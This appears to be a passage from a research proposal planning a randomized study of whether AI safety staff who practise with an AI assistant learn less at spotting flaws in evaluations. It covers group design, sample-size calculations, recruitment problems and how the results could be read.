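Participants would be randomly assigned to the two groups. Both groups would have the same documentation and learn the right answers after each practice case. Otherwise, the group with AI might do better only because it got more feedback, a difference that Trattner's protocol also controls. Both groups would practise for the same number of hours, because employers pay for hours, and the experimenters would record how many cases each person finished. Every test would use new cases of similar difficulty.

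On the last day, everyone works with a capable AI from a different developer, as staff might if they lost or distrusted their usual assistant. Testing this in a separate group would require many more people. The session comes after the unaided test so that the AI can't teach anyone how to do that test. The experimenters should also run this AI alone on the same cases to see whether the people add anything.

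Participants would have to take the unaided tests in a supervised room or with their screens recorded, because many people in the Trio pilots used AI after being told not to. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning, but safety staff who had just sat a test without AI would probably guess that another was coming. Some would then practise more carefully, so the study might underestimate how much people fail to learn in ordinary work.

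To reduce the number of participants needed, this design leaves out a group with no practice, so it could not show whether practising with AI is better than not practising at all.

### How many participants?

The number depends on how big a difference the study needs to detect, expressed as *d*, a multiple of the typical spread between individuals. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as they assumed. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people in each group is approximately

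n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. In the Trio experiment *d* was about 0.74, which gives 15.7 / 0.55, or 29 people per group. A true difference of 0.5 would require 63 people per group, and 0.2 would require more than 390.

I would plan for an effect of 0.5 at most. The Trio experiment was small, and small studies that find a clear effect tend to exaggerate it. Nobody knows how much of its gap would have remained after two weeks. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the new study would have to recruit about 79 per group, or 158 in total.

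Few studies have recruited nearly that many specialists. Chen and colleagues had 28 safety researchers, and Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 experts. Money is a smaller obstacle, since 126 people working 12 hours each would cost about $227,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. It would be harder to persuade safety teams to release that many people in the same few weeks, and colleagues in different groups might tell each other about the cases.

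Many practitioners may also refuse to take part. When METR (2026) ran an experiment that barred developers from using AI on a random half of their tasks, 30% to 50% of them said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others declined to join. If the safety staff who depend most on AI stay away, the study will leave out the people whose results matter most. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. Twelve hours is a much smaller request than months of restricted work.

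Experimenters can manage with fewer people by adjusting for each person's score on the first test. If scores on the first and last tests had a correlation of 0.7, this would cut the number needed by about half, from 63 per group to around 32.

The experimenters could also randomise skills instead of people. One person would use AI when practising how to find leaked answers but not when practising how to find faulty scorers, and another would do the reverse. Each person then serves as their own comparison. If people's scores on the two skills had a correlation of 0.5, about 32 people in total could be enough to detect a difference of 0.5. However, some effects of AI may spread from one skill to the other. If using the assistant made people give up sooner on everything, this design would not detect it.

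### What the results could show

If the group that practised with AI did worse in the delayed unaided test, that would be the first direct evidence that safety staff learn less when they practise with AI. Only a comparison with the first test could show whether anyone had also got worse. If the AI group scored lower than it had in the first test and the other group did not, deskilling would be a possible explanation, but six hours is a very short time to lose a skill in. It is more likely that people would have become less careful.

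Finding no significant difference would not show that practicing with AI is harmless. With 63 people in each group, the margin of error on *d* is about ±0.35, so even if the two groups had identical averages, the true gap could be a third of the typical spread between individuals. Ruling out a gap of that size would take a much larger study.

Group A might also do better, possibly because AI let people work through more cases in six hours. Records of how many cases they finished would help to check that explanation. If Group A did better, an organisation could encourage practice with that assistant on that kind of flaw. Coding cases are easier to write, so they would probably make up most of the test. If the gain appeared only in those cases, the organisation should be more cautious about applying the result to safety arguments.

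The results from the final day could affect how an organisation responds to a gap. If group A did worse than group B when working alone but equally well with the independent AI, a reserve model might cost the organisation less than hours of unaided practice. The experimenters would still need to check which flaws each group missed, in case group A was only repeating what the AI found.

None of these results would show the effects of using AI every day for years. It would be hard to forbid half of a safety team to use AI for that long, so evidence about long-term use will probably have to come from testing the same staff repeatedly. A high score on planted flaws also wouldn't prove that someone can catch real ones. To check that, an organisation would have to keep people's scores and see, over several years, whether those who scored well were also the ones who found the serious problems in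 its evaluations.
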